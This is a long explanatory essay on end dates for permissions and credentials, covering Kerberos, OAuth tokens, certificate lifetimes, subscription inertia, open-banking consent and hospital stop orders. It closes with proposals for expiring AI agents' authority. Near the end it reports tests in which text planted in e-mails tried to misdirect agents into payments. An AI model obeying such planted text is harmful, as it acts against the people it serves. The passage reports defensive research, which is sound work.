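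NIST's main reason was that risk changes faster than a three-year cycle can track, so its guidance aims at "near real-time risk management". Software constantly gains new features and flaws, and a two-year-old assessment may describe a system that has since changed substantially. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST also expected decisions about risk to become more timely and efficient, and recommended a gradual transition. The argument is strong where software can measure the danger. A program can check every night whether a security setting is still on, while an official who reviews the system every three years might not find out until the third year.

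GovInfoSecurity reported that a number of agency technology chiefs had been slow to change. NIST still made the approach part of its main risk framework in a revision published in December 2018.

The benefits NIST described were predictions, and later events give only indirect evidence about them. In a December 2024 directive, CISA wrote that badly configured cloud services had led to break-ins, and it ordered agencies to install automated tools that check their settings. The deadline was April 2025, almost eleven years after NIST's guidance. This suggests that some agencies had given too little attention to the monitoring that was supposed to replace the end date. It doesn't prove that the change failed, because agencies had also moved many services to the cloud and faced more attackers in the meantime. The condition that monitoring must come first is important because an official who drops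 a fixed date before the monitoring works has neither safeguard.

The government relaxed the end dates on authorizations for its systems and later imposed end dates on administrators' access to them. There are reasons to treat the two differently. Reauthorizing a large system takes a lot of work, and an official can hardly refuse if the system pays pensions. Renewing an administrator's role takes a minute, and a lapse at a quiet time harms nobody. The two renewals also require different information. Monitoring software can detect that a system is missing a security update, but it can't determine whether someone who now works in marketing still needs access to the payroll files.

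## Tokens and certificates that expire and renew themselves

An administrator whose role has expired has to request it again, but most programs can renew their access without new approval. A program that reads a company's mail may get a new token every hour for years because somebody once clicked "allow".

Engineers gave tokens and similar credentials end dates mainly to limit the damage from theft. A stolen or forgotten credential stops working on its end date even if nobody has noticed the loss. An end date can also make a principal decide again whether a grant should continue, but only if renewal requires a person.

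### Why Kerberos tickets lasted eight hours

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology built Kerberos in the 1980s so that people could safely use mail, printers and files from any workstation on its network. A user types a password once and receives a main ticket, a kind of token, which the workstation uses to fetch tickets for individual services.

*Designing an Authentication System* (Bryant, 1988) explains the design through an invented conversation between two programmers. Euripides worries that somebody could copy the tickets a user left on a shared workstation and use them "for all eternity". Athena proposes a program that destroys tickets when the user logs out. Euripides answers that people will forget to run it, and that a thief may already have copied the tickets as they crossed the network. They decide that tickets should expire after eight hours, about as long as a working session.

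Athena soon notices that if the user logs out after two hours, a thief can still use the copied ticket for another six. The programmers have to add a second credential that works for only a couple of minutes.

*Kerberos* (Steiner, Neuman and Schiller, 1988) describes the real system, which by then served 5,000 users. A ticket for a single service could never outlast the main ticket, so someone with three hours left on the main ticket got at most three hours of access to any service. By contrast, the court orders issued under Section 702 will remain in force for months after the law expires.

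When the main ticket expired, the user had to type the password again. This confirmed who the user was, but not whether they should still have an account. Accounts had a separate expiration date for that, usually a few years after registration.

### Leases and lost contact

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) uses end dates to deal with lost contact rather than theft. Computers on a network often keep copies of files from a central server, which saves time but can leave them with outdated versions. In the paper's scheme, each copy comes with a lease. Until the lease ends, the server must get approval from the computer holding the copy before anyone changes the file.

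If that computer has crashed or lost its connection, the server cannot get approval. If the lease had no end date, the server would have to block the change indefinitely or go ahead and risk leaving the computer with an outdated copy. With a ten-second lease, the server waits at most ten seconds. The disconnected computer can use its own clock to determine when the lease has ended, so the machines don't need to exchange a message. However, a computer with a slow clock might keep using its lease after it has expired on the server.

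Machines can renew short leases with little extra traffic. If a computer reads files *R* times a second and each lease lasts *t* seconds, the traffic needed to check for changes falls to roughly 1/(1 + *Rt*) of what it would be if the computer checked at every read. Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads a second, so a ten-second lease cuts that traffic to about 10%, and a thirty-second lease to about 4%. Total server traffic with ten-second leases was 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired.

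A computer can also extend its leases before they run out, which avoids delays. Gray and Cheriton point out that an idle computer would then keep extending leases on files nobody was using. A lease would stop the retailer's agent if it lost contact with the firm, but a forgotten agent that stayed connected would likewise keep renewing its authority.

### One consent and thousands of tokens

OAuth is a widely used standard for letting one online service act on a person's account at another. Before it, people often had to give an outside application their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains that they could not limit what the application did or for how long, and could cut it off only by changing the password, which also cut off every other application that used it.

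Suppose the retailer's owner connects a bookkeeping program to the firm's mailbox at nine on Monday morning:

1. The program sends the owner to the mail provider's sign-in page, which lists what the program wants to do, such as read mail.
2. The owner signs in and agrees.
3. The provider gives the program an access token that works for an hour and a refresh token that may last for months.
4. Until ten o'clock, the program presents the access token whenever it fetches mail.
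5. At ten, the mail server rejects the access token. The program sends the refresh token to the provider and gets a new access token, without involving the owner.

If the program runs around the clock, it repeats the last step about 8,760 times a year based on one consent. If all 360 of the agent's permissions worked this way, software would make more than three million renewals a year, and all 360 would still be in force at the end of the year.

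The hourly expiry is still useful because some access tokens are hard to cancel early. These tokens contain everything the mail server needs to check them, so it can accept them quickly, without contacting the provider. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* requires applications to accept one-hour tokens, because the ministry could not cut off a thief who stole an eight-hour token until it expired.

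Each refresh also lets the provider check whether the owner has withdrawn consent. *Short-lived tokens with Long-lived authorizations* notes that tokens under the first version of OAuth often lasted a year or indefinitely, and that some services had trouble enforcing withdrawals of consent. With tokens that last an hour, the program loses access within about an hour after the owner withdraws consent, but the owner still has to decide to withdraw it.

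### Refresh tokens that last as long as programs use them

Refresh tokens have end dates too, but programs can easily renew them. Microsoft's last 90 days by default, and each use returns a new one, so a program that runs once a month can avoid ever reaching the limit. Google's refresh tokens stop working after six months without use, according to *Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* (2019).

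These idle limits do end some forgotten grants. If the firm stops using the bookkeeping program in January and the program stops using its access, it loses that access by July. But a program can stay active long after anybody needs it. Nango, which advises developers who connect to Google accounts, recommends using each token at least every few days so that it never sits idle for six months. Developers have a fair reason to do this, since customers dislike software that suddenly stops working, but it also means that the one automatic limit that might have ended a forgotten consent never takes effect.

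Microsoft is stricter with applications that run entirely inside a web page. Their refresh tokens last 24 hours, and any replacement expires when the original would have. After the 24 hours, users usually see only a page reload and don't have to enter a password.

Changing a password after a suspected break-in may also protect the owner less than expected. Microsoft cancels some refresh tokens when the password changes, but not those held by programs on a company's own servers. It also leaves an old refresh token valid after issuing its replacement, so a thief with a copy may be able to keep renewing it.

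### Shorter lives for website certificates

A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the website named in the address bar. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, under rules they set together with browser makers in the CA/Browser Forum. The forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cut the maximum life of a certificate in stages. Twenty-five issuers voted for the change, none against, and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla supported it.

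*SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) gives the dates, and The SSL Store's *Industry to Shift to 47-Day SSL/TLS Certificate Validity by 2029* estimates the number of renewals:

| Certificates issued from | Maximum life | Renewals a year |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | about 1 |
| March 15, 2026 (now in force) | 200 days | about 2 |
| March 15, 2027 | 100 days | about 4 |
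| March 15, 2029 | 47 days | about 8 |

The forum's main reason is that a certificate records what was true on the day it was issued. If the retailer sells an old web address, it may still hold a working certificate for that address. If it also had some control over a visitor's connection, it could impersonate the new owner's site. Certificate authorities also make mistakes, and researchers sometimes find weaknesses in the encryption. Shorter lives remove bad certificates sooner in all these cases.

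The forum is also shortening how long an authority may reuse a check of who controls a web domain. Under the previous rules, an authority could reuse a check for up to 398 days and then issue a certificate valid for another 398, so a valid certificate could depend on a check more than two years old. By March 2029, the limits will be 10 days for reusing a check and 47 days for a certificate, which will reduce the maximum age of the check to 57 days.

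Authorities can also revoke bad certificates before they expire. In some circumstances they must do so within 24 hours, but the CA/Browser Forum concedes that this doesn't consistently happen, even when everyone knows which certificates are bad. The browser also has to check for the revocation, often by querying another server, which can be slow or fail to respond, whereas it needs only a clock to enforce an end date. This is strong evidence for expiry over revocation where a credential may already be in the wrong hands.

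According to the CA/Browser Forum (2019), some authorities had backdated certificates to avoid rules that took effect on a certain date. A shorter maximum life limits this abuse because a backdated certificate expires sooner.

### What an automatic renewal checks

A company with 50 certificates could once replace about one a week by hand. When certificates last only 47 days, it will have to replace more than one a day, so most companies will need to automate the work. The forum describes wider automation as a side benefit of the change.

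Automatic renewal commonly uses a protocol called ACME. Software on the website's server asks an authority for a new certificate, and the authority replies with a random code. The software puts the code at a set address on the site or in the domain's public records. If the authority finds the code there, it takes this as evidence that the applicant controls the domain and issues the certificate.

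This check is better than a manager's glance at a list of permissions, because software can't approve a renewal out of habit. But it tests only control of the domain. Suppose the retailer sets up a separate site for a Christmas sale and forgets about it. The server will renew the site's certificate about eight times a year for as long as the firm keeps the domain, whose registration may also renew automatically on the firm's credit card. Nobody has to ask whether the site should still exist or whether its old order form still exposes customers' addresses.

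Some certificates also name the company behind a site, so the authority has to check the company's identity. Under the new schedule, it may rely on that check for up to 398 days. The check can show that a company has closed, but not that the company no longer wants the site.

### When nobody renews in time

Missed renewals have caused serious outages. In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software cut off mobile data or phone service for tens of millions of people in Britain and Japan. The certificate was inside a supplier's product, so the phone companies may not have known there was an expiry date to track. In February 2020 Microsoft let a certificate expire, which locked people out of Teams for several hours.

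A lapse can also remove a safeguard. In 2017, intruders copied data on more than 140 million people from the credit bureau Equifax. The company had a device to inspect traffic, but its certificate had expired, so it couldn't read encrypted messages and let everything through uninspected. This avoided disrupting customers but also helped the intruders. Staff noticed the suspicious traffic as soon as they installed a new certificate.

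People easily forget a task that comes up once a year or less, so frequent automatic renewal should prevent many missed renewals, but it also creates new kinds of failure. Encryption Consulting's *Stronger Security with TLS Certificates in 47-day Validity by 2029* warns that software may obtain a new certificate but fail to install it. The renewal log then shows no problem, and the site goes down when the old certificate expires.

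### Shorter tokens at npm after an attack

The npm registry distributes packages of code that programmers build into their own software. In September 2025 a self-copying program called Shai-Hulud stole credentials from people who maintain packages and used them to publish infected versions of those packages. GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 compromised packages.

GitHub then shortened the life of new tokens that can publish packages. They now last 7 days by default, down from 30, and 90 days at most; before, there was no maximum. In December 2025 GitHub also canceled an older kind of token that never expired.

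A second wave of the attack hit hundreds more packages in late November, about two weeks before the old tokens stopped working, so it is weak evidence of whether the full set of limits helps. I expect the limits to have only a modest effect on this kind of attack, because Shai-Hulud used stolen tokens almost immediately, and a seven-day limit rarely stops a thief who needs only a few minutes. They should help more with tokens that leaked long ago, for example in an old log file.

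The npm limits also require a maintainer to decide whether to create a new token each time one expires. A token for an abandoned project will probably lapse. But the maintainer makes this small decision alone, and frequent publishers can avoid it by letting a build service obtain a fresh credential for each release, as GitHub encourages. This improves security because there is no long-lived token to steal, but the maintainer approves the link between the build service and the package only once, as the retailer's owner does with OAuth.

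### Two end dates on one credential

A credential can have a short term that limits how long a stolen copy works and a longer one that prompts a decision about renewal. Kerberos added something similar because some jobs ran longer than an ordinary ticket lasted. A stolen long-lived ticket would have stayed usable until it expired. Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia explains that a program that fetched new short-lived tickets by itself would have needed constant access to its secret key, which was even riskier.

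Neuman (1989), in *Proposal for long-lived revocable tickets*, suggested renewable tickets with a second expiry date, stored in a field called "renew_till". Software can renew such a ticket repeatedly until that date, which Microsoft describes as a limit on the combined life of all the renewals. After that, the user or program has to prove its identity again. This check still tests identity rather than whether the ticket is needed, but the design shows that automatic renewal can have a fixed limit.

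Watson (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, a draft standard, applies a similar idea to consent. Watson stresses that a refresh token never renews the user's permission; it only obtains new access tokens while the permission lasts. In one example, a user consents for ten days and the application must exchange its refresh token at least every seven:

| Day of exchange | Days the new refresh token may sit unused | Days of consent left |
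|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 |

All access ends on day 10 unless the user agrees again, no matter how much the application has been used. As in Kerberos, no token may remain valid after the authority it depends on has ended.

Services can already limit consent this way, but Watson thinks the risk of sudden interruptions may have discouraged them. Under the draft, services would tell applications both dates so that the applications can warn users in time. The draft would not require an end date for consent, and Watson allows an indefinite authorization to have a token with an idle limit.

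Permissions that end on different dates are also a problem in the draft. If one refresh token covers several of them, Watson recommends giving the application only the earliest date. The application might then ask the user to renew all of them, including those that weren't about to expire, and the user would probably agree.

The two dates also create very different amounts of work for people. Software could renew the retailer's tokens three million times a year without anybody noticing. If each of the 360 consents lasted three months, the owner would have to make 1,440 decisions a year, or about four a day.

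## Subscriptions, bank-data permissions and hospital orders

An owner with four consents to consider every day will renew some deliberately, renew others without much thought and forget the rest. Whether the end dates help depends on how many of the forgotten consents somebody still needed. Few researchers have counted wanted and unwanted grants separately. But there is some evidence about the proportions from paid subscriptions and apps' access to bank accounts, which large numbers of people have had to renew, and from hospitals that have tried stopping some treatments by default.

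### What happens when a payment card is replaced

A subscription is a grant that renews automatically. The customer lets a company charge a card every month until the customer cancels. When the card expires or goes missing, the old details stop working, and the subscription usually ends that month unless the customer enters new ones.

Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used this switch to study ten large American services, which they could not name. Their data came from a payment card network and covered August 2017 to December 2021. They followed 635,021 subscriptions on accounts whose card changed 6, 12 or 18 months after the customer signed up.

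In an ordinary month, the average service lost about 2% of its original subscribers. In the two months around a card replacement, it lost about 8% a month, or roughly 12 extra subscribers in total for every 100 who had signed up. The loss is spread over two months because the data do not show exactly when each new card took over.

Some of those customers might have moved the subscription to another card while they waited for the new one. Einav and colleagues checked whether people went back to using the account and found that spending on groceries and gas recovered completely. This makes it less likely that switching cards explains the drop, though a few people may have moved only the subscription.

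To estimate how long people had been paying for things they didn't want, the researchers built a simple model. Let *v*ₜ be what the service is worth to a customer in month *t*, minus its price. It drifts over time:

*v*ₜ = ρ*v*ₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here ε is a random change in the customer's interest, and ρ sets how much of last month's interest carries over. An attentive customer cancels once *v* falls below zero. In most months each customer pays attention only with probability λ, but they always do in the month their card is replaced. A big drop at replacement means that many people had already lost interest without canceling, so λ must be small.

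The average estimate of λ was 0.18, meaning that a customer thinks about a given subscription once every five or six months. For one service it was below 0.05, or less than once in 20 months. Inattention raised revenue by an average of 87% over what the services would earn if customers always paid attention, with a range of 14% to 230%. At the service with the largest increase, customers stayed for an average of 14.2 months, instead of the 3.9 months they would have stayed if they had always paid attention.

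### Who lost a subscription they wanted

Under that model, everyone who leaves when a card changes had already stopped wanting the service, so the lapse removes only unwanted grants. But Einav and colleagues also tried a second model, in which customers are always attentive but dislike the bother of canceling or entering a new card. Some of them lose a service they value because it isn't worth the bother of entering the new card. Inertia raises revenue even more in this version, by 120% on average.

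The two models fit the data about equally well. The researchers think inattention matters more, but call their evidence circumstantial. About a fifth of the accounts that stopped paying for two months or more came back to the service before the 25-month observation period ended, which suggests that most of the lost subscriptions were unwanted. This is only a rough guide, because the figure covers every kind of cancellation. Some people may have returned for a new season of a television show rather than because they had left by mistake, and others may have missed the service but never returned.

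Einav and colleagues also estimated what would happen if every subscription ended after six months unless the customer renewed it. The extra revenue from inertia would fall by 45% in the first model and 48% in the second. About half would remain because a customer who loses interest in February may still be paying in June. Monthly renewals would remove nearly all of this revenue but also make satisfied customers renew twelve times a year.

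These estimates assume that the same people would sign up under either rule, which the sunset paradox makes doubtful.

### A newspaper that offered both defaults

Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, tested this with people who had not yet agreed to anything. From May to August 2018, a large European newspaper showed randomly chosen trial offers to new readers who reached its paywall. The trials lasted two or four weeks and were free or cost €0.99. Some became paid subscriptions unless the reader canceled, and others ended unless the reader renewed.

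In both cases, the subscription after the trial cost €19.99 for the first two months and €34.99 a month from then on. Readers could cancel by calling the newspaper, writing to it or using its contact page. They could renew with one click on a link in an e-mail, or at the paywall whenever they came back.

The researchers followed subscriptions until April 2020. They left out one of the eight offers, a free two-week trial that ended by itself, because a technical error had let readers take it without entering payment details. The other seven went to 1,389,869 readers, of whom very few subscribed to anything:

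| | Trials that renewed automatically | Trials that ended automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who saw the offer | 786,191 | 603,678 |
| Subscribed during the trial period | 0.22% | 0.34% |
| Subscribed at some point in the next 20 months | 0.27% | 0.30% |
| Share of days subscribed in those 20 months | 0.072% | 0.075% |

(The percentages combine the group figures that the paper reports, and they count every kind of subscription to the newspaper.)

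Offers that renewed automatically attracted 35% fewer subscribers during the trial period than offers with an end date. The end date therefore raised take-up by just over half, close to the 60% estimate for bills in Congress. Some of these readers surely wanted two free weeks and never meant to pay, so the increase in serious commitments was smaller. Even so, this is better evidence for the sunset paradox than the surveys, because people were making real choices about their own money.

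In the first months after the trial, people offered automatic renewal were subscribed for a 20% to 38% higher share of days than people whose offers had an end date. The advantage then shrank, and within about a year the groups with an end date had overtaken them. Over the whole 20 months, the two kinds of offer led to almost the same amount of subscribing, but the end date spread it over more people and changed which subscriptions survived.

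Many of the subscriptions that automatic renewal preserved were unwanted. Miller and colleagues studied readers who had taken a two-week newspaper trial for €0.99. Of the 85 who were still subscribed after their trial renewed automatically, about half did not visit the newspaper's site in the following two weeks. The share was the same among 400 readers who were no longer subscribed after their trial ended. The subscribers did view about twice as many pages on average, and two weeks is a short time to judge reading habits. But a subscription that someone pays for and never uses is a fair example of a grant that should have lapsed.

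The researchers also estimate that an inertia-prone reader who wanted to cancel had an 85% chance of failing to do so in any given month. At that rate, 38% would still be paying after six months and 14% after a year. The implied 15% monthly chance of cancelling is surprisingly close to the figure in the American card data, in which customers paid attention in about 18% of months.

The groups with expiring trials ended up with more subscribers in the long run. After allowing for the price and length of the trials, 7% fewer readers subscribed during the 20 months if their offer renewed automatically. The lapses therefore don't seem to have cut off many readers who wanted to stay, since that should have left the groups with expiring trials with fewer subscribers.

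A lapsed newspaper subscription is an easy case, though, because a reader who misses the paper can go to the site, see the paywall and renew in a minute. When the retailer's reordering permission lapsed, there was no such warning before the warehouse ran empty.

### People who know they won't cancel

Miller and colleagues estimate that 46% of readers were prone to inertia, but only about 8% of those were unaware of it. The others knew they might forget to cancel and avoided the automatic offer unless the trial was worth the risk. Studies of existing subscribers leave out those who avoided it.

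The same awareness could help explain the sunset paradox. An owner who knows that nobody in the firm will ever withdraw a permission has good reason to refuse it, and an end date removes that reason.

But I doubt that owners are as wary of permissions as newspaper readers are of subscriptions. A forgotten subscription takes €34.99 from the reader's account every month, whereas a forgotten permission to approve refunds costs nothing until something goes wrong and never appears on a card statement. People therefore have much less experience of regretting a permission.

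The seller's interests differ from the customer's here. Automatic renewal earned the newspaper about 2.5 cents more for each reader who saw an offer, although the difference was no longer statistically significant by month 16. A company that looks only at the first few months will probably choose automatic renewal.

### Reconnecting a bank account every 90 days

Since September 2019, detailed European rules have governed how outside apps read people's bank accounts. With the customer's consent, a budgeting app can show accounts at several banks on one screen, and a bookkeeping program can import a retailer's payments overnight.

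The directive behind these rules requires two proofs of identity whenever a customer looks at an account online, including through an app. If banks had required this check every time, few such apps could have survived. The rules therefore allowed banks to skip it when an app read only balances and recent transactions, as long as the customer repeated the check at least every 90 days.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts the technical rules, found that banks applied this exception very differently. The EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards amending Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2022) explains that some banks asked for the check every 90 days and others more often. A third group required it every time, so apps could not fetch data while the customer was away. A customer who connected accounts at four banks had to authenticate at least 16 times a year,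 often on different dates.

The bank also had mixed motives. It was liable if it failed to protect the customer's data, so it had reason to check often. But some banks compete with the apps, and a tedious renewal makes them less attractive to customers. The industry submission *Response to public hearing on the Consultation paper* called this interference anticompetitive. It argued for a single opt-in and an easy way to opt out, as with direct debits. That would have replaced expiry with a permission that continues until the customer ends it.

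### How many connections broke

The best available figure for the losses comes from one app provider with many users. The OBIE, which set standards for open banking in Britain, reported that this provider lost about 13% of its active customers every 90 days. At that rate, about 57 of every 100 customers would be left after a year.

The 90-day rule broke about 30% of the provider's connections. Screen scraping, an older method in which an app logs in as the customer and copies what it sees, had no such limit. An end date that applies only to the safer kind of access gives companies a reason to prefer the other kind.

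TrueLayer's *Explaining changes to the 90 day rule for open banking access* gives a higher figure, reporting that many businesses saw more than half of their customers abandon a service when asked to authenticate again. TrueLayer sells connections to bank accounts, so it had an interest in ending the rule, and the businesses that complain are probably those that lost the most.

The apps caused some of the losses. According to OBIE's *Improving Customer Journeys*, many banks offered a shorter process for the 90-day check, but some apps sent customers through the full consent process again. The lapse rate therefore depends on the design of the renewal process as well as on what customers want.

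None of these figures separates wanted permissions from unwanted ones. If someone tried a budgeting app in January and forgot about it, the rule works when the app loses access to their salary and spending data in April. But the rule does harm if the retailer's bookkeeping program stops importing payments the week before a tax deadline. Both cases count as lost customers, and I know of no study that asked people which had happened to them.

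In its *Regulator Assessment* (2021), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority did not quantify the benefits of changing the rule because it had no data to predict how many more customers the apps would keep.

### Two repairs to the 90-day rule

The FCA decided to end the repeated bank check anyway, citing wasted time, poor customer experiences and high drop-out rates in its policy statement (quoted in Duncan, 2021, *FCA 90-day rule change ‘huge win’ for Open Banking industry*). Of the 90 responses to the consultation, only three objected to removing the check, and two wanted the FCA to go further.

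In return, the FCA's *PS21/19* (2021) required apps to reconfirm the customer's consent. The customer only has to answer yes or no every 90 days, according to Finextra's *FCA's amendment to the 90 day PSD2 rule comes into effect*. The rules changed on March 26, 2022, and Phillips-Jones notes that the FCA expected most banks to apply the exemption by the end of that September.

Like a new Kerberos login, the repeated bank check confirmed who the customer was but not whether they still needed the app. The FCA dropped the check but still has customers decide every 90 days whether to keep the app connected. This should keep many wanted connections from lapsing while giving people a regular chance to end the others, though I would like to see figures on how many now say no.

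The drawback is that the company behind the app now asks customers to confirm access, and it has a strong incentive to make "yes" the easier button. The Financial Services Consumer Panel, which advises the FCA on behalf of consumers, argued that it is most secure for people to give consent directly to the bank that holds their data. It also warned that reminders could be exploited for fraud. A customer who is used to messages asking them to confirm access to their bank account may well answer a fake one.

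The EBA had less freedom, because the directive requires authentication and only a change in the law could remove that requirement. Some of the 1,278 responses to its own consultation asked it to abolish the repeated check for apps. In April 2022 the EBA (2022) announced that it would instead lengthen the interval between checks to 180 days. It also proposed to bar banks from requiring authentication more often when an app reads the account, unless they have evidence of unauthorized or fraudulent access. The European Commission put the change into a delegated regulation.

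Some consumers and banks feared that a longer interval would give intruders more time, while others wanted a year or more. The EBA replied that customers can withdraw consent at any time and that supervisors oversee the apps. However, the right to withdraw consent gives little protection to customers who have forgotten an app, because they will not think to use it.

If each renewal still lost 13% of customers, the longer interval would leave 76 of every 100 after a year instead of 57. But a longer term preserves unwanted connections as well as wanted ones, so a forgotten app can now read an account for up to six months. The British approach keeps the same term and makes renewal easier, which better preserves the connections people want without also protecting the ones they have forgotten.

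### Catheters that come out unless somebody objects

Hospitals offer a more direct comparison between a lapse and a reminder. A patient may need a urinary catheter, a tube that drains the bladder, after surgery or during a serious illness. The catheter often stays in after the need has passed because removing it is no one's most urgent task, and the risk of infection grows each day.

Loeb and colleagues (2008), in *Stop Orders to Reduce Inappropriate Urinary Catheterization in Hospitalized Patients*, ran a randomized trial with 692 patients at three Canadian hospitals. Half received usual care, in which the catheter stays until somebody orders its removal. The other half had an order written in advance for nurses to remove the catheter unless the patient met one of several listed criteria for keeping it.

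Patients with a stop order spent 1.69 fewer days with a catheter they didn't need and 1.34 fewer days with a catheter overall. Since total time fell by no more than unneeded time, the orders seem to have removed hardly any catheter time that patients needed. Nurses had to put a catheter back in 8.6% of the stop-order group and 7.0% of the usual-care group. That difference could be chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a real increase. It also found no clear reduction in urinary infections (19.0% against 20.2%).

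The design explains much of why default expiry did so well here. The nurse who carried out the order was at the bedside, had a short list of reasons to keep the catheter and could check them in a minute. A manager reviewing access rights knows far less about each permission. Patients who still need a catheter also tend to show signs of it within hours, and a nurse can put one back.

A reminder, by contrast, is a note in the chart or a message on a screen that prompts the doctor to consider whether the patient still needs the catheter. If the doctor ignores it, the catheter stays, so a reminder is a form of periodic review. Meddings and colleagues (2010), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis*, pooled studies of both methods and found that together they reduced the rate of catheter-related infections by 52% and the time patients spent with a catheter by 37%.

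Taken separately, stop orders shortened catheter use by a statistically significant amount. Reminders had a larger average effect, but it varied so much between studies that it could have been due to chance. These results therefore don't show that expiry beats review. Most of the studies were also not randomized, and hospitals often changed other things at the same time. A later review by the same lead author, from 2014, found much the same pattern. A good reminder may do as well as a stop order, though its effect depends more on who reads it.

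### Drugs that stopped too soon

Hospitals also put end dates on drug orders. American hospitals that treat Medicare patients must have a rule that stops a drug after a reasonable time if the doctor did not say how long to give it. This prevents a short course of treatment from continuing for weeks by accident. But patients who still need the drug depend on somebody renewing the order in time, and lapses have done harm.

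*Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (Koppel et al., 2005) describes a large teaching hospital where antibiotic approvals generally expired after three days. On the second day, staff put a warning sticker in the patient's paper chart, but doctors did most of their work on the computer and often missed it. Most of the junior doctors surveyed had seen gaps in antibiotic treatment because nobody had renewed the approval in time.

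These grants were wanted, but they lapsed because the warning went where the doctors no longer looked. A gap in treatment is also harder to notice than a missing catheter, because the patient may feel no different for a day or two while the infection has time to recover.

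## End dates on the authority of AI agents

An AI agent's permission may end when it is halfway through a job and nobody is watching, whereas a nurse can check on a patient whose drug order has lapsed. The agent's designers therefore have to decide in advance what stops and what continues. Researchers proposed several ways to do this in 2025 and 2026. Most of them give the agent very short permissions that software renews, backed by a longer grant from a person.

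### How agents get and keep authority

Much of an agent's authority comes from connected accounts, which use the same kind of self-renewing OAuth tokens as the retailer's bookkeeping program. Surapani and colleagues point out that an OAuth permission to read files doesn't record which task it is for, which files the task needs, how often the agent may use it, or that it should end when the task does.

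Agents also ask for approval as they work, and a user can often turn one answer into a standing rule by choosing an option such as "always allow". *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined several toolkits that developers use to build agents. One of them, LangGraph, kept approvals with no expiry and no way to withdraw them. Two others, LangChain and OpenHands, carried out approved actions without checking whether the approval was still valid.

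*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) uses the term "authority persistence" for credentials or permissions that an agent keeps after the original interaction, and treats this as a different kind of risk from lasting memory. An agent that can still pay old invoices is more worrying than one that only remembers them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that only 72 of 435 works dealt with authority at all. Those works offered ways to grant and check permissions, but almost no ways to revoke them during use or let them expire.

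For ordinary users, *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes a setting that controls what happens to an agent when its task is finished, so no end date is needed. The strictest option removes the agent's access, links to other software and scheduled jobs, and the user has to start or install the agent again. A milder option lets the agent stay but not act unprompted, and the mildest lets it act unprompted within its original task. Removing scheduled jobs matters as much as removing access, because a monthly delivery from a retailer, for example, would otherwise keep coming.

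### Permissions that shrink as agents pass them on

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a digital credential that identifies the user, the agent and what the agent may do. The user's signature lets a shop or bank confirm that a particular person sent the agent. The credential extends OAuth, so it can carry an end date like other OAuth tokens. A person could also give an agent separate credentials for work and private life, so a service could refuse to mix the two.

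Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, makes end dates compulsory. Each permission names a resource, an operation, some conditions and a lifetime τ, which has to be finite. When an agent passes authority to a sub-agent, two rules apply:

*K*_child ⊆ *K*_parent and τ_child ≤ τ_parent

A parent agent can give its sub-agent fewer permissions than it holds, or permissions that expire sooner, but never additional permissions or later end dates. The system allows an action only if every agent in the chain has an unexpired permission for it.

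If a job needs authority for months, a controller has to renew it at intervals, and a log records each renewal. An auditor could at least use the log to see how long the authority had lasted in total. But the controller can be a program, so the log may fill with renewals that no person considered.

Tallam tested the core of the design on 5,000 randomly generated chains of delegation. The core calculated the remaining authority correctly every time and rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on more authority than the parent had. The test used simulated agents and services, so it shows that the arithmetic works but not that a company could run the system.

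*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, a system for agents that run on a schedule when no user is present. The owner signs a standing delegation, which sets the agent's maximum authority, its schedule and a firm end date. The standing delegation can't carry out any action itself. At the start of each working cycle, software uses it to issue a short-lived task delegation without asking the owner. The software also fetches the owner's latest rules, so any change the owner makes applies from the next cycle. Kaul and colleagues have not yet published test results.

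*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) limits how many calls a permission allows as well as how long it lasts. In its sample policy for a bank, a permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment, and the agent must already hold a valid permission to look up the balance. An agent can pass a permission to a sub-agent only for the same action, and the sub-agent's permission can't allow more calls or expire later than the agent's own. Each handover also reduces the number of further handovers allowed, which limits the length of the chain.

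In tests on 949 simulated attacks, in which text planted in e-mails and other material tried to misdirect an agent, AgentCap cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 46% to 5% with the model GPT-4o and from 33% to zero with GPT-5.4. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 3 and 7 percentage points respectively. The end dates probably contributed little to this protection, because a fraudulent payment made within a grant's 30-second lifetime satisfies the end date just as well as an honest one. Most of the protection seems to come from other checks, such as whether the recipient of a payment appears in a trusted source. In a separate scenario, AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls, while a version with only lifetimes and budgets let eight calls through before the budget ran out.

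### A refund agent over thirty days

These designs fit together in the retailer's firm. Suppose that at noon on June 1 the owner signs a grant that lets the agent make refunds of up to $50 each for 30 days. Whenever the agent starts a batch of refunds, software issues it a task token that lasts one hour and covers 20 refunds. The agent can pass part of that authority to a sub-agent that handles damaged goods. On the last day, the authority would end like this:

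| Authority | Begins | Ends | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's grant | June 1, noon | July 1, noon | The 30 days are over |
| Task token | July 1, 11:30 | July 1, noon | It can't outlast the grant, so it gets half an hour instead of an hour |
| Sub-agent's token for 5 refunds | July 1, 11:45 | July 1, noon, or after the fifth refund | It can't outlast the task token |
| Refund ordered at 11:50 for payment on July 3 | July 1, 11:50 | No automatic end | The payment company has already accepted the order |

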